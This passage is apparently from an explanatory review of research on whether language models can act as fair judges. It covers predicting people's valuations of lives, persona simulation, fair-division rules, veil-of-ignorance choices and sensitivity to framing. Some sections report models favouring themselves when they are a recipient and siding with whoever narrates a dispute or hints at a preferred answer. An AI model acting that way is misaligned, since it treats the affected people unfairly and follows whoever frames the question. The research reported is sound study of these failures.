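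They can then work out that a model that always recognised the majority's preference, but was otherwise as inconsistent as GPT-5.4, would have a correlation of about 0.378 with people's choices. GPT-5.4 reached 0.326 when it answered at once, which is 86 percent of that. This percentage is the estimated share of pairs in which the model identifies the majority preference. With reasoning, it rises to 92 percent. The calculation treats the model as guessing in the remaining pairs, so it would still pick the more popular life in half of them.

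Both estimates have standard errors of about 12 percentage points, so the model may be recognising the majority every time. They also depend on the assumption that it recognises the majority as often in close pairs as in lopsided ones. If it does better when nearly everyone agrees, the true share of pairs in which it recognises the majority is lower than estimated.

### Income against years of life

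Because income and age at death varied independently, the researchers could calculate how much income people would give up for a longer life, and do the same for the model. When GPT-5.4 answered at once, its choices gave longevity 44 percent more weight relative to income than people's choices did. After reasoning, they gave it 126 percent more. If an average respondent would give up 10 percent of her income for a certain increase in lifespan, the model's choices imply giving up about 14 percent when it answers at once and about 21 percent after reasoning.

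The model valued avoiding hardship at work 32 percent less than people did when it answered immediately, and 75 percent more when it reasoned first. People's choices about health and year of birth were too noisy for a useful comparison with the model's.

Abdel Haq and colleagues conclude that the model's immediate answers are consistent with people's valuations. This is only just true, since the 95 percent confidence interval for longevity runs from about 2 percent below people's valuation to 91 percent above it. A health service that relied on the model could value an extra year of life roughly as its patients do, or give up nearly twice as much of their income for it as they would.

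The evidence is better for the parts of the stories that didn't vary, such as careers, marriages and friendships. When the researchers expressed the value of each template's fixed content in terms of income, the model's immediate valuations rose one for one with people's, and the two were closely correlated. But the order of the stories swayed the model's immediate answers about five times as strongly as people's, and in the opposite direction. Results also varied between models, with the much smaller GPT-4o mini valuing longevity 72 percent less than people did.

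### Whose taste in lives?

Each story describes both a person and her circumstances, so respondents were comparing positions. But the question doesn't specify whose tastes to use. Someone who can't stand folk music might turn down Mia's life because he would hate the music, or he might imagine loving it as she does. When GPT-5.4 compared Mia with a married person who earned more, its reasoning summaries favoured the married life, treating Mia's lack of a spouse and children as a drawback and her passion for music as an advantage. According to the story, Mia's devotion to her band and siblings "guided her life and every decision", and nothing in it suggests that she wanted a spouse or children.

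A model can therefore predict the average American's choice correctly and still misjudge what Mia's life was worth to Mia. The experiment can't detect this, since Mia and the others are fictional and have no rankings of their own. The way the researchers paired the stories also meant that no one had to compare a woman's life with a man's.

The results are also averages. If one person in five really prefers the less popular life, a model that always sides with the majority is wrong about that person every time. To be responsive to persons, a judge must change its valuation with the individual's tastes and needs, and one follow-up test comes close to measuring this. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children. In another version, they added the respondent's answers to eight questions about attitudes to matters such as long life, money, hardship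 and risk.

The model still matched between 66 and 68 percent of choices in every version. The new information changed its choices far more than simply repeating the original question did, but the changes didn't bring them closer to what the respondents wanted. Someone who knew each respondent's settled preference would have matched 85 percent, so there was plenty of room for improvement. But eight general attitudes may not be enough to reveal that preference, even if the model interpreted them perfectly.

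### People who share a category

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) measured how much simulated people differ from one another. They asked 640 Korean personas, each with a written life history, questions from two national surveys, mainly using GPT-6-sol, a newer OpenAI model. In the original questionnaire, respondents pick a first and second choice from a list of policies. Two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair between 3.7 and 7.6 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 47 percent for two personas matched in the same way.

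The life histories made little difference. With no persona, the model's support for a policy differed from the public's by 41 percentage points on average. Giving the model a persona's sex, age, education and region reduced the gap to 30 points, and with the full life history added, the gap was 31 points.

The personas also often got the differences between groups wrong. Jang and colleagues made 110 comparisons in which one real group favoured a position more than another group did. The personas reproduced the direction of the difference in 49 cases and reversed it in 51. For instance, Koreans over 60 were slightly more likely than those under 30 to prefer stricter environmental penalties to voluntary efforts, but personas over 60 were the least likely of any age group to do so.

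The models were better at this when the researchers built personas from the records of 498 people surveyed for a 2017 public deliberation on nuclear reactors, perhaps because those records included party affiliation. When two groups' support for finishing the reactors differed by more than five points, the models usually identified which group was more in favour. But their estimates of each group's support were wrong by 10 to 32 points on average, depending on the model.

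Simulated people may not correct each other even when they can talk. In the main experiment, Jang and colleagues had personas debate in groups of six, and between 35 and 50 percent of them changed sides. The researchers then reran the debates with each persona seeing only its own contributions. In five of the six models tested, the groups finished with almost the same balance of opinion, on average, as in the original debates. A simulated conversation between Ana and Ben might therefore look like a good discussion but reveal very little about how either would respond to the other.

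These are opinions about policy, which people may hold for reasons unrelated to their own lives. The lack of variety would matter just as much for the grant, because a judge that attributes the same tastes to nearly every wheelchair user of Ana's age will give the choir singer a ramp she doesn't want.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* found that models exaggerate how far political views explain attitudes to gender roles. It also compared models with a simple lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with similar demographics. On American social attitudes, the table was right 59 percent of the time, and the best of four models only equalled it. On values in 63 countries, the table was right 39 percent of the time, and no model exceeded 28 percent. Similarly, in the life-story experiment, always picking the life that most people prefer would have matched more choices than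 GPT-5.4 did.

The same models often described a whole population well. When the prompt described one American at a time and asked how likely that person was to choose each answer, the pooled estimates were close to the real distribution. The models were worse at predicting which people held which view. Americans with different levels of education differ by less than five percentage points on whether the government should provide for everyone, but in the answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model in the comparison, they differed by 74 points. The more capable models in this group exaggerated such differences at least as much as the smallest one did, though newer models are now available.

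### Some populations are easier to predict

Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, found that models' errors are larger for some countries than for others, which might make a health service less willing to accept errors about individuals than if they were equally large for everyone. They compared nine open models with survey answers from 59 countries, measuring how closely a model's spread of answers matched that of real people of a given country, age, sex, education or income. Most of the models were more accurate for countries with higher incomes, wider internet use and better-rated governments. They did well for North America, Europe and Australia, and badly for Egypt, Jordan and Iraq.

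In their example of Iraq, over 95 percent of respondents trust their family completely, compared with about 60 percent of Americans. GLM-4-9B, the most accurate of the models overall, predicted around 40 percent for both countries. On more than half of all the questions, its answers for Iraqis were closer to Americans' answers than to Iraqis' own, which is similar to the music lover's mistake of judging other people by his own tastes.

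Sometimes a model has the right information but doesn't use it because of how it was prompted. Asked in English whether Jordanians would put freedom or security first, Qwen2.5-72B gave freedom a probability of 100 percent. Asked in Arabic, it gave security 79 percent, much closer to the 90 percent of Jordanians who choose it. Prompting in the local language usually raised accuracy, but for half of the models tested this way, the gains went mainly to some language groups, which replaced one inequality in accuracy with another. All nine models date from 2023 or 2024, and current ones may know more about Jordan, but the Korean results suggest that newer models can still have trouble applying such knowledge to particular groups.

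### When a model's guess beats a person's

People are also bad at guessing what others think, so a model's errors should be compared with theirs. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *From Fallback to Frontline*, using 120 online comments. At least 50 members of a group, such as women, said whether they found each comment toxic. Other people and several models then estimated what percentage of the group had found it toxic. A single estimate from a good model was more accurate than a single person's, even when that person belonged to the group. It was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own verdicts.

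The explanation is statistical. Suppose 80 percent of women find a comment toxic. If we ask one woman for her own verdict and use it as our estimate, we get 100 percent or 0 percent, and the expected squared error is

0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16.

Averaging the verdicts of k randomly chosen women reduces the expected squared error to 0.16/k. A model that always answers 60 percent is 20 points too low, so its squared error is 0.2² = 0.04, which we could match by averaging four women's verdicts. Averaging 50 would give a much more accurate estimate than the model, because asking the model again doesn't reduce its bias.

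Amin and colleagues expect models to have the advantage when the group is broad, when only a few people are available to ask, or when those people are outsiders. Women guessing men's verdicts, for example, made much larger errors than men did. They expect this advantage to shrink for small or very specific groups. In a second set of data, on the safety of chatbot replies, every model's error grew as the group narrowed from college graduates to female graduates to Black or Latina female graduates. However, several models did better on young men without a college education than on young people as a whole.

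A model can also get a good average score by guessing sensible percentages without noticing any difference between groups. Amin and colleagues therefore tested whether estimates tracked the real difference between two groups across comments. The best models did about as well as people when the groups were women and men. When the groups were men and non-binary people, members of those groups did significantly better than several of the models. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.31 with the real differences, compared with 0.05 to 0.08 for those models.

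Reasoning sometimes made the estimates worse. One model had to estimate how many non-binary people would find a comment containing "MEN ARE TRASH" toxic. It reasoned that non-binary people aren't men and so weren't the target, and answered 42 percent, when the true figure was 89 percent. Amin and colleagues found that reasoning models tended to judge toxicity by their own standard instead of estimating what the group would say. Something similar may have happened with the life stories, where reasoning helped GPT-5.4 predict choices but moved its valuation of longevity further from people's.

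This is good evidence for using models to estimate what a large group thinks when nobody can survey it properly. It doesn't apply to the town's grant, where the judge needs to know Ana's own preference about the ramp. One woman's verdict is a poor estimate of what women in general think, but asking Ana about her own preference involves no sampling error. She may still exaggerate or have learned to expect too little.

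### Training on groups and asking for more answers

Developers can make a model better at predicting a group's views by training it further on survey data. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, did this with survey respondents in Singapore, grouped by sex, age, ethnicity and religion. The models had to predict each subgroup's most common answer. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, was right 57.4 percent of the time without extra training. Seven small open models averaged 45 percent before training. After training on 50 subgroups, they gained 17.4 percentage points on 48 combinations of these traits that they had not seen, such as Malays aged 25 to 34. The best of them reached 72 percent.

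However, the new combinations used the same 214 survey questions as the training data, so a model could have improved a good deal just by learning the usual Singaporean answer to each question. The improvement was much smaller when the models had to explain a view in their own words.

Training improved predictions for some subgroups more than others. Before training, the models were better at predicting young, male, Chinese or Christian people. Training raised accuracy by 20.7 points for Malays aged 25 to 34 but by only 15.5 for those aged 55 to 64, who had been among the worst predicted. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst subgroups narrowed overall. But Tan and colleagues report that the gap widened, from 28 to 34 percent of the worst subgroup's error, on a measure that also counts how far off the wrong answers were.

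That second result is less bad than it sounds, because errors had fallen for everyone and a gap of similar size is larger relative to a smaller error. Across combinations of age and ethnicity, the gap between the largest and smallest average errors fell slightly, from about 8 to 7 percent of the answer scale. A more serious concern for an AI judge is that the training data contained only each subgroup's most common answer, which teaches the model to give that answer for every member. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this may silence minorities within a group, so the choir singer might be worse off with the trained model.

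Without retraining the models, Jian and colleagues gave them a subgroup's real answers to three related survey questions before asking them to predict its answer to another. This raised accuracy for most models and made it more equal between countries for almost all of them. With GLM-4-9B, the typical variation between countries fell from 4.9 to 2.6 percent of average accuracy. A keyword search for related questions worked well. Letting the model rewrite the search first was riskier, since it could retrieve material that confirmed the model's existing assumptions. Training on people's or another AI's preferences between responses, a common way to make models more helpful, brought no consistent improvement.

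Whether extra information improves a prediction depends on what the information is about. Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, had a model write personas from people's film reviews, shopping histories or answers to other surveys, then used the personas to predict how demographic groups would answer a new survey. They measured error as the share of answers that would have to change to match the real distribution. On a survey of American social attitudes, the error was 16.9 percent with no information about the group and 15.1 percent with a single fact, such as "You are male". It was 16.9 percent again with personas based on film reviews, and 16.3 percent with those based on shopping.

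Part of the problem was that the model had to guess which group a reviewer or shopper belonged to and often guessed wrong. Predictions improved substantially when Lee and colleagues assigned personas to groups correctly. Personas based on answers to other questions in the same survey gave the best results, which improved as the researchers included more answers. Predictions for small groups improved most.

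Lee and colleagues measured success only for groups, so their results don't show that a longer record would make a model right about any one person. They do suggest that a judge would probably learn more from a few direct questions about how Ana spends her week than from years of her shopping receipts. The person asking could also find out whether she wants the ramp.

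## Which rule of fairness do models apply?

Once the town knows what the ramp and the concerts are worth to Ana and Ben, and has put those values on a common scale, the judge only has to apply a rule. Researchers can study this step separately by giving a model everyone's values and asking for the fairest outcome. The model doesn't have to guess anyone's tastes, so researchers should be able to tell from its choices whether it maximises the total value, raises the minimum, equalises values or avoids envy.

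### Telling one rule from another

A single choice rarely shows which rule a model applies. A model may pick the ramp because it gives the worst-off resident more, since Ana gets 50 instead of 30, or because it narrows the gap between the two residents, which is 20 with the ramp and 70 with the concerts. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, constructed a problem that separates four rules. With Ana and Ben as the recipients, three objects are worth 45, 20 and 35 to her and 35, 40 and 25 to him, and whoever divides them may give an object to neither.

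| Ana gets | Ben gets | Ana's value | Ben's value | What the division achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Second | 45 | 40 | No envy |
| Third | First | 35 | 35 | Equal values |
| First | Second and third | 45 | 65 | Highest minimum |
| First and third | Second | 80 | 40 | Highest total |

A division is *envy-free* if nobody prefers another person's share to their own. In the first row, Ana values Ben's share at only 20, and Ben values hers at 35, so neither wants to swap. In the second row they do equally well, but Ana envies Ben because his object is worth 45 to her.

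We can check for envy without comparing one person's welfare with another's. Ana values Ben's share by her own tastes, and multiplying all her values by ten would not change which divisions she accepts. A model could therefore choose an envy-free division without any extended sympathy. Envy-freeness also doesn't help with the grant, because the residents share whichever option the town picks and have nothing to swap.

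The total and the minimum do require comparisons, and both belong to one family of rules. The *power mean* of n people's utilities, all positive, is

M(p) = [(u₁ᵖ + u₂ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ)/n]^(1/p).

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, which ranks outcomes for a fixed group in the same order as the total. Lower values of p give more weight to people who are worse off. As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, which ranks outcomes by the product of the utilities, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. For the grant, the family gives:

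| p | Ramp | Concerts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 60 | 65 |
| ½ | 59.6 | 59.9 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 59.2 | 54.8 |
| −1 | 58.3 | 46.2 |
| −∞ (minimum) | 50 | 30 |

The ramp scores higher than the concerts when p is below about 0.47. If a model's rule is a power mean, we can therefore infer from its choice whether its p is above or below that value. A rule that only equalises is not a power mean, because it ranks 35 each above 45 and 65, and every power mean ranks them the other way round.

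### What models do when asked to be fair

Hosseini and Khanna took ten problems from a 2007 questionnaire in which Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe asked people for the fairest way to divide a few objects and sometimes a little money. They put each problem 100 times to four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B.

People made the values as equal as possible in 31 percent of their answers, while no model did so in more than 9 percent. The models chose the highest total in 17 to 36 percent of answers, compared with 12 percent for people. The models avoided envy in 26 to 51 percent of answers, and people did so in 44 percent.

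In one problem, three people share four objects. One division is worth 45 to each of them. Another is worth 48, 60 and 52, and nobody envies another's share. A third of the human respondents chose the equal division, although all three people do better under the other one. GPT-4o proposed the equal division once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did. The models' proposals differ from many people's choices here, but strong Pareto supports avoiding the equal division.

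The results changed when the models could pick from a menu of finished divisions. GPT-4o and Claude now chose the equal division in this same problem more than 80 percent of the time. Gemini and Llama almost never chose equal divisions from any menu, and Gemini mostly picked the division with the highest total.

Hosseini and Khanna read the models' explanations and found that the models often worked greedily, giving objects one by one to people who valued them highly. That method often avoids envy or produces a high total, but it seldom finds the one division that makes everybody's values equal. Even when told that it cared about equality, GPT-4o found the equal division only about 17 percent of the time, and the other models did worse. So the open question partly tested how well the models could search, and the menu is better evidence of which rule they favour. A current model should have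 no trouble searching through the ways to divide four objects, so its answers to the open question may be quite different.

In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) tested three of the same models on a much larger scale. They generated random problems, typically with five people and 15 objects, and told GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to divide the objects fairly. Some envy is often unavoidable when objects can't be split, so they used a weaker standard, *envy-freeness up to one good*. A division meets it if, whenever one person envies another, removing a single object from the other's share would end the envy.

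The models achieved 92 to 94 percent of the highest possible total value, but averaged only 17 to 36 percent on the envy standard. A score of 35 percent means that one person values their own share at 35 percent of what they would value another person's share at with its best object removed. A standard algorithm that maximises the product of the utilities, like the power mean with p at 0, always meets the envy standard and still reached 86 percent of the highest total. Compared with this algorithm, the models gained six to eight percentage points of total value but lost most of the protection against envy.

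This seems to contradict Hosseini and Khanna, who found that the same three models avoided envy fairly often. Task differences probably explain most of the conflict. Hosseini and Khanna's problems were small, and a model could avoid envy by throwing an object away, whereas Cookson and colleagues required it to hand everything out. When there were only as many objects as people, their models also tended to give everyone one object, and the envy scores were much higher.

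The answer format also differed. Cookson and colleagues asked for a list of who gets what, with no reasoning. When Hosseini and Khanna required their models to answer immediately in a fixed format, several models more often gave each object to whoever valued it most.

The third difference is whether everyone's values add up to the same total. In Hosseini and Khanna's problems, each person's values usually add up to 100. Cookson and colleagues let the totals vary, so one person's total could be more than twice another's. Giving each object to the person with the highest value for it then favours people with large numbers. The models' envy scores were better on real cases from Spliddit, a website for dividing goods, where every user distributes 1,000 points.

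If Ana's numbers are twice as large as Ben's, she may care twice as much, or she may just use bigger numbers. A model that adds up their numbers treats her as caring twice as much, which is the kind of comparison Jevons thought nobody could make. Whoever writes the prompt would have to specify whether the numbers share a unit, and they couldn't do that if the town hadn't settled the question.

Cookson and colleagues also found that the wording of the goal matters. Asking explicitly for envy-freeness up to one good improved the scores, but they still fell as people's totals moved further apart. When the researchers presented the same condition as a mathematical puzzle, without mentioning fairness or goods, the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini stopped falling, but Claude still favoured the total. So GPT-4o and Gemini could follow the rule more closely than they did when the prompt was about fairness.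 The researchers therefore recommend stating the chosen rule as a formula. They also suggest letting the model interpret what people say they want and leaving the division to a conventional algorithm.

### A high total, or just an unequal result?

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) also concluded in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* that most models favour the total. They had 20 models hand out questions, one at a time, to 12 smaller language models of varying ability. They treated each question as a benefit to its recipient, like an offer of work. Efficiency is the number of correct answers relative to the cost of producing them. Fairness is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, so it equals 1 when every recipient gets the same number of questions. Each allocating model's score is fairness multiplied by efficiency.

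| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, the best model | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| GPT-5, the worst model | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Choose at random | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Choose whoever has had least | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Choose among the most efficient | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |

These results don't fit the conclusion very well. An allocator that aimed only to maximize the total should come close to an efficiency of 122, but no model reached 70. All 20 models also distributed the questions less equally than random choice did, and 15 of them scored lower than random choice. Their allocations were quite unequal, but they didn't achieve most of the efficiency that could have justified the inequality.

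Part of the explanation, according to Shi and colleagues, is that several models that rank highly as chatbots relied more on recipients' initial ratings than on their actual performance. The test also showed the models only the three most recent rounds, whereas the simple rule that favours efficient recipients used each recipient's whole record. A model trying to maximise the total might therefore have had difficulty doing so.

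When Shi and colleagues limited explanations to one sentence, the models' allocations became less equal and more efficient. DeepSeek-V3's fairness score fell from 0.59 to 0.45. This is consistent with the effect of answer format on dividing objects, and suggests that these models give each thing to whoever scores highest when they have little room to reason. Threatening the models with penalties for inequality raised fairness scores by 0.08 on average. The benchmark can't show how a model would treat Ana and Ben, because its recipients differ in ability but have no needs or tastes.

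### Searching for the exponent

If a model follows a power mean, a researcher can find its p by asking a series of questions. *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation* (Becquey, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) develops a method for doing this with losses instead of benefits. Because losses are bad, the scale is reversed. When p is 1, the rule minimises the total loss, and as p grows towards infinity, it approaches minimising only the largest individual loss.

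Suppose we measure everyone's loss from the best position, which is worth 100. The ramp then leaves losses of 50 for Ana and 30 for Ben, and the concerts leave 70 for Ana and none for Ben. The concerts have the smaller total loss, but the ramp has the smaller maximum loss, and they tie when p is about 1.26. If the model chooses the ramp, its p must be higher than that, and we can use the next question to divide the remaining range. On average, the method needed ten questions or fewer.

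Becquey and colleagues ran the search 100 times from each end of the scale on GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Llama 4. In a scenario about disaster relief, searches that started at p = 1 ended near the total for every model. When the searches started at infinity, the models tended to give more priority to whoever would lose most. Llama 4 was more egalitarian in this scenario than Llama 3 and Gemma 3, which were closer to the total.

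The researchers suspect that the early questions hinted at the answer the user wanted, and that the models' answers shifted to match. A search that discards part of the range after every answer can't recover from a misleading early answer. Becquey and colleagues suggest mixing in random dilemmas to weaken the effect. Until that works, an estimated p describes how a model responds to a particular series of questions, and a town shouldn't expect the same p to apply to the decision about the grant.

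### When the model has a share of its own

An impartial judge's verdict should not change when it turns out that the judge is one of the people affected. Hosseini and Khanna tested this with the problem about three people and four objects. In one version the decision-maker is a bystander, and in others it is one of the three recipients. People's answers did not differ significantly between the two versions that Herreiner and Puppe had given them. The models' answers did change. The table shows what the second and third persons received in each model's most common answer:

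| | Second person, model as bystander | Second person, model in that role | Third person, model as bystander | Third person, model in that role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 40 | 52 | 54 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 20 | 52 | 54 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40 | 40 | 52 | 97 |
| Llama 3 70B | 20 | 20 | 97 | 97 |

The change from 52 to 54 comes only from slightly different values in the second version. The other changes occur because the objects were divided differently. As the second person, Claude usually threw away an object worth 20 to itself and almost nothing to the others. GPT-4o gave up even more. Gemini, as the third person, took two objects worth 97 and left the second person with 20.

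These models were not consistently selfish or generous, which makes their bias hard to correct. But some of the most common answers made up only about a third of a model's responses, and the order in which the prompt listed people and objects also affected the answers. The models' new role may therefore not explain the whole change.

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people, always making the model one of the recipients. The human judgments came from 150 people who had imagined being one of four pirates dividing ten pieces of treasure. Some said whether their share was acceptable, and others said whether they wanted to keep it or swap with another pirate. Each model answered the same questions in the same order.

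Models and people broadly agreed on which standards matter most. Both were most likely to approve of a share if the division was envy-free, and next most likely if the share was worth at least a quarter of the treasure to its owner. Both were less satisfied with weaker guarantees, such as envy-freeness up to one good. But people accepted shares that met only a weaker guarantee about half the time, while most models accepted them far less often and the most advanced reasoning models hardly ever did.

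The models also traded more uniformly than people did. When a swap would benefit both pirates, every model took it in more than 80 percent of cases, while people took it in fewer than half. A substantial share of people made a swap that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off, which most models never did. Overall, the models gave the same answer as the person they were matched with between 55 and 67 percent of the time. GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest model tested, did so 61 percent of the time, less often than a much smaller model.

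Han and colleagues describe the models as more rule-based than people. This can be a drawback in a judge, because many real cases have no exactly fair division, and a model that requires one would reject compromises that the people concerned would have accepted. If the town asked a model to answer as Ana whether she could accept 25 hours a month in the hall, the model might well refuse when she would have agreed.

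The rule the models followed also depended on the question. The researchers used another model to classify the written reasoning of three models. When asked whether a share was acceptable, the models usually checked it against a fair fraction or looked for envy. When asked whether to swap, they mostly reasoned about their own gain, unless the division was already envy-free. This may be why models that never sacrificed anything in one experiment did so in another. "Would you like to swap?" prompts a pirate to think about his own treasure, whereas Hosseini and Khanna had asked for the fairest division.

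*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) found much more generosity in a simpler setting, the dictator game. One player offers another a fraction of a sum of money and keeps everything if the other refuses, so a purely selfish player offers nothing. Most of the ten open models tested offered about half, at least in some versions of the prompt. Gemma 3 was the clearest exception and offered nothing.

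To measure aversion to inequality, Cook and colleagues used a formula based on one by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. For offers up to half, the value of an offer to the first player is

v(p) = (1 − p) − α(1 − 2p),

where 1 − p is the share they keep, 1 − 2p is how far ahead they end up, and α measures how much they dislike being ahead. Offering nothing is worth 1 − α, and offering half is worth ½, so half is better when α is above ½. Cook and colleagues cite an estimate for people of about 0.4. Of the nine models for which they could estimate α, eight were above 1.4.

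By this measure most models are far more averse to inequality than people are, yet they had rarely equalised when dividing objects. The tasks probably explain this too, since an equal division is easier to find for money than for objects. The models also recognised the game, and several justified their offers by citing research on what players usually accept. Their offers may therefore reflect published findings about people's behaviour as well as any rule of their own.

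Cook and colleagues then disguised the game. In one version with the same payoff structure, a currency trader offers an institutional buyer a discount of p and keeps the full value if the buyer refuses. Offers moved towards zero, and both Llama 4 models offered nothing. The researchers took this as evidence that models' aversion to inequality is fragile. It could also be a reasonable response to a different situation, since few people think a trader owes an institutional buyer an equal share. A judge that considers whole positions should take into account whether the other party is a stranger or an institution. The experiment can't show whether the models responded to that difference or failed to recognise the same problem in new words.

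The model's role had a similar effect. The Mistral Small and Llama 4 models recommended offering almost nothing when asked to advise the first player, but most of them offered close to half under at least one wording when asked to be that player. Unlike a judge, an adviser may reasonably take its client's side, so a town should be careful not to let one resident phrase the question to the model as a request for advice.

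### Choosing behind a veil

Dong, Ma and colleagues, in *Fairness Behind the Veil*, a pilot study from 2025, gave four open models a veiled prompt much like the one Neuman proposes. Each model chose among four societies and would be randomly assigned to the high or the low income in the one it chose. The last column of the table, which is not part of the study, gives a power mean that would select each society:

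| Society | High income | Low income | Average | A rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100,000 | $10,000 | $55,000 | Average (p = 1) |
| B | $60,000 | $30,000 | $45,000 | Geometric mean (p = 0) |
| C | $50,000 | $35,000 | $42,500 | p = −1 |
| D | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | Minimum (p = −∞) |

All the models avoided A, despite its having the highest average. Phi-4 consistently chose D, while Gemma 3 and Qwen3 favoured B or C.

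Behind the veil each society is also a gamble, so the last column doesn't show that Phi-4 follows Rawls's rule of fairness. A model that cared nothing for fairness would still choose D if it were cautious enough about risking the low income in the other societies, and so would a model that valued equality for its own sake. The exponent p could measure adherence to Rawls's rule, caution about risk or a preference for equality. Harsanyi welcomed this connection between risk and fairness, but Rawls rejected it.

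A model's attitude to risk could well influence its answer. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, gave six models and 100 people three tasks: flying a drone through unpredictable wind, deciding how urgently a patient needs treatment, and investing money. In each task they recorded how dangerous the situation seemed to the model and how cautiously it acted, so they could distinguish a model that overlooks a danger from one that accepts it.

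Five of the six models ranked in the same order from most to least cautious in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. All six fell within a narrower range than people did. Five models is a small sample, and Sun and colleagues used neither a veil of ignorance nor any of the models from the pilot. But a generally cautious model will probably also be cautious about which income it might receive. Two models with the same view of fairness could then choose different societies. This would bring back the problem with Vickrey's observer, because if the prompt is only "you will be one of these people", the model is left to judge every position by its own attitude to risk.

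Other results from the pilot cast doubt on whether the models were considering what might happen to them. Dong and colleagues added three levels of social mobility, meaning the chance of moving from the low income to the high one. In D the two incomes are equal, so mobility makes no difference. Yet models chose D 190 times and never chose its low-mobility version, and Phi-4 picked the high-mobility version in all 100 of its answers. The models may have favored high mobility because it sounds good.

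In a third survey, the models knew where they would start and could stay or move. When they started with the $100,000 income in society A, they chose to stay in only eight of 100 answers. In 61, they moved to C, where nobody earns more than $50,000. Even a very cautious self-interested person would be unlikely to do this. The models seem to have judged which society was better and ignored their own place in it. If they did the same behind the veil, their choices are weaker evidence of their attitude to risk than the wording of the prompt suggests, and perhaps stronger evidence of their view of fairness.

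A researcher could find out by asking about the same incomes in two more ways. The first question would offer the model a gamble between the two incomes, without describing a society. The second would have the model choose as an outsider for other people, half of whom are certain to get the low income and half the high one. If the model still chose D as an outsider, its reason could not be fear of drawing the low income itself. The grant question is of this second kind, because the town knows which resident is Ana and which is Ben, and the model will be neither of them.

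## Do verdicts change when only labels or the narrator change?

Models often divided objects differently when they were to receive a share themselves. An outside judge receives no share, but someone still has to describe the case to it. Ana, Ben or the town clerk could write the prompt that describes the grant. If all three report the same facts, a judge that satisfies label invariance will reach the same verdict whoever writes the prompt.

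### The same quarrel in other words

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested how much the way a conflict is told affects a model's verdict. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They then had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, all from 2024 or the first half of 2025, decide whether to blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one.

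Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rewrote the posts. Its surface edits removed a sentence, added an irrelevant one or changed a detail such as the weather. It also retold the whole story in two ways. One version kept the first person but dropped the forum's language and ended with "Am I at fault?" The other used the third person and called the narrator "the main person".

Models sometimes change their verdicts even when nothing in the prompt changes, so the researchers first ran every original post three times. GPT-4.1 failed to give the same verdict all three times in about 4 percent of cases, and DeepSeek V3 in about 13 percent. The other columns show how often a rewritten post got a different verdict from the one the model usually gave the original:

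| Model | Disagrees with itself | Surface edits | Retellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% |

On average, surface edits changed no more verdicts than we would expect from the models' own inconsistency, while retellings changed about three times as many. The change of narrator seems to explain only a small part of this. The first-person retelling, which kept the same narrator and removed only the forum's way of talking, changed 21.3 percent of verdicts, and the third-person one changed 27.3 percent. The models may have recognised the forum and copied its habits, since its readers usually side with whoever is posting. Without the forum's language, the verdicts shifted from blaming one party towards blaming both or neither.

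The instructions affect verdicts about as much as the story does. For 100 of the original posts, moving the same instructions into a separate system message changed 22.5 percent of verdicts, and asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8 percent. These posts included an unusually large share of cases with no clear culprit, where verdicts change most easily. Four models built to reason at length, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still changed 19 percent of their verdicts in similar tests.

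Changing a single line can change the verdict in a close case. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody when the post ended with a question, but three blamed him when it ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead. A human reader might also take that line as a sign of his attitude, so the change isn't purely stylistic. The result is still worrying for anyone who describes their own case badly.

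Neither retelling gives the other party's account, so these figures don't show what would happen if Ben described the dispute instead of Ana. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite a study by Cheng and colleagues that comes closer to testing this. When models received opposing framings of conflicts from the same forum, they endorsed both sides in nearly half of the cases. If a town let one resident put the question to the model, the model might endorse that resident's side.

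### Giving the judge an identity

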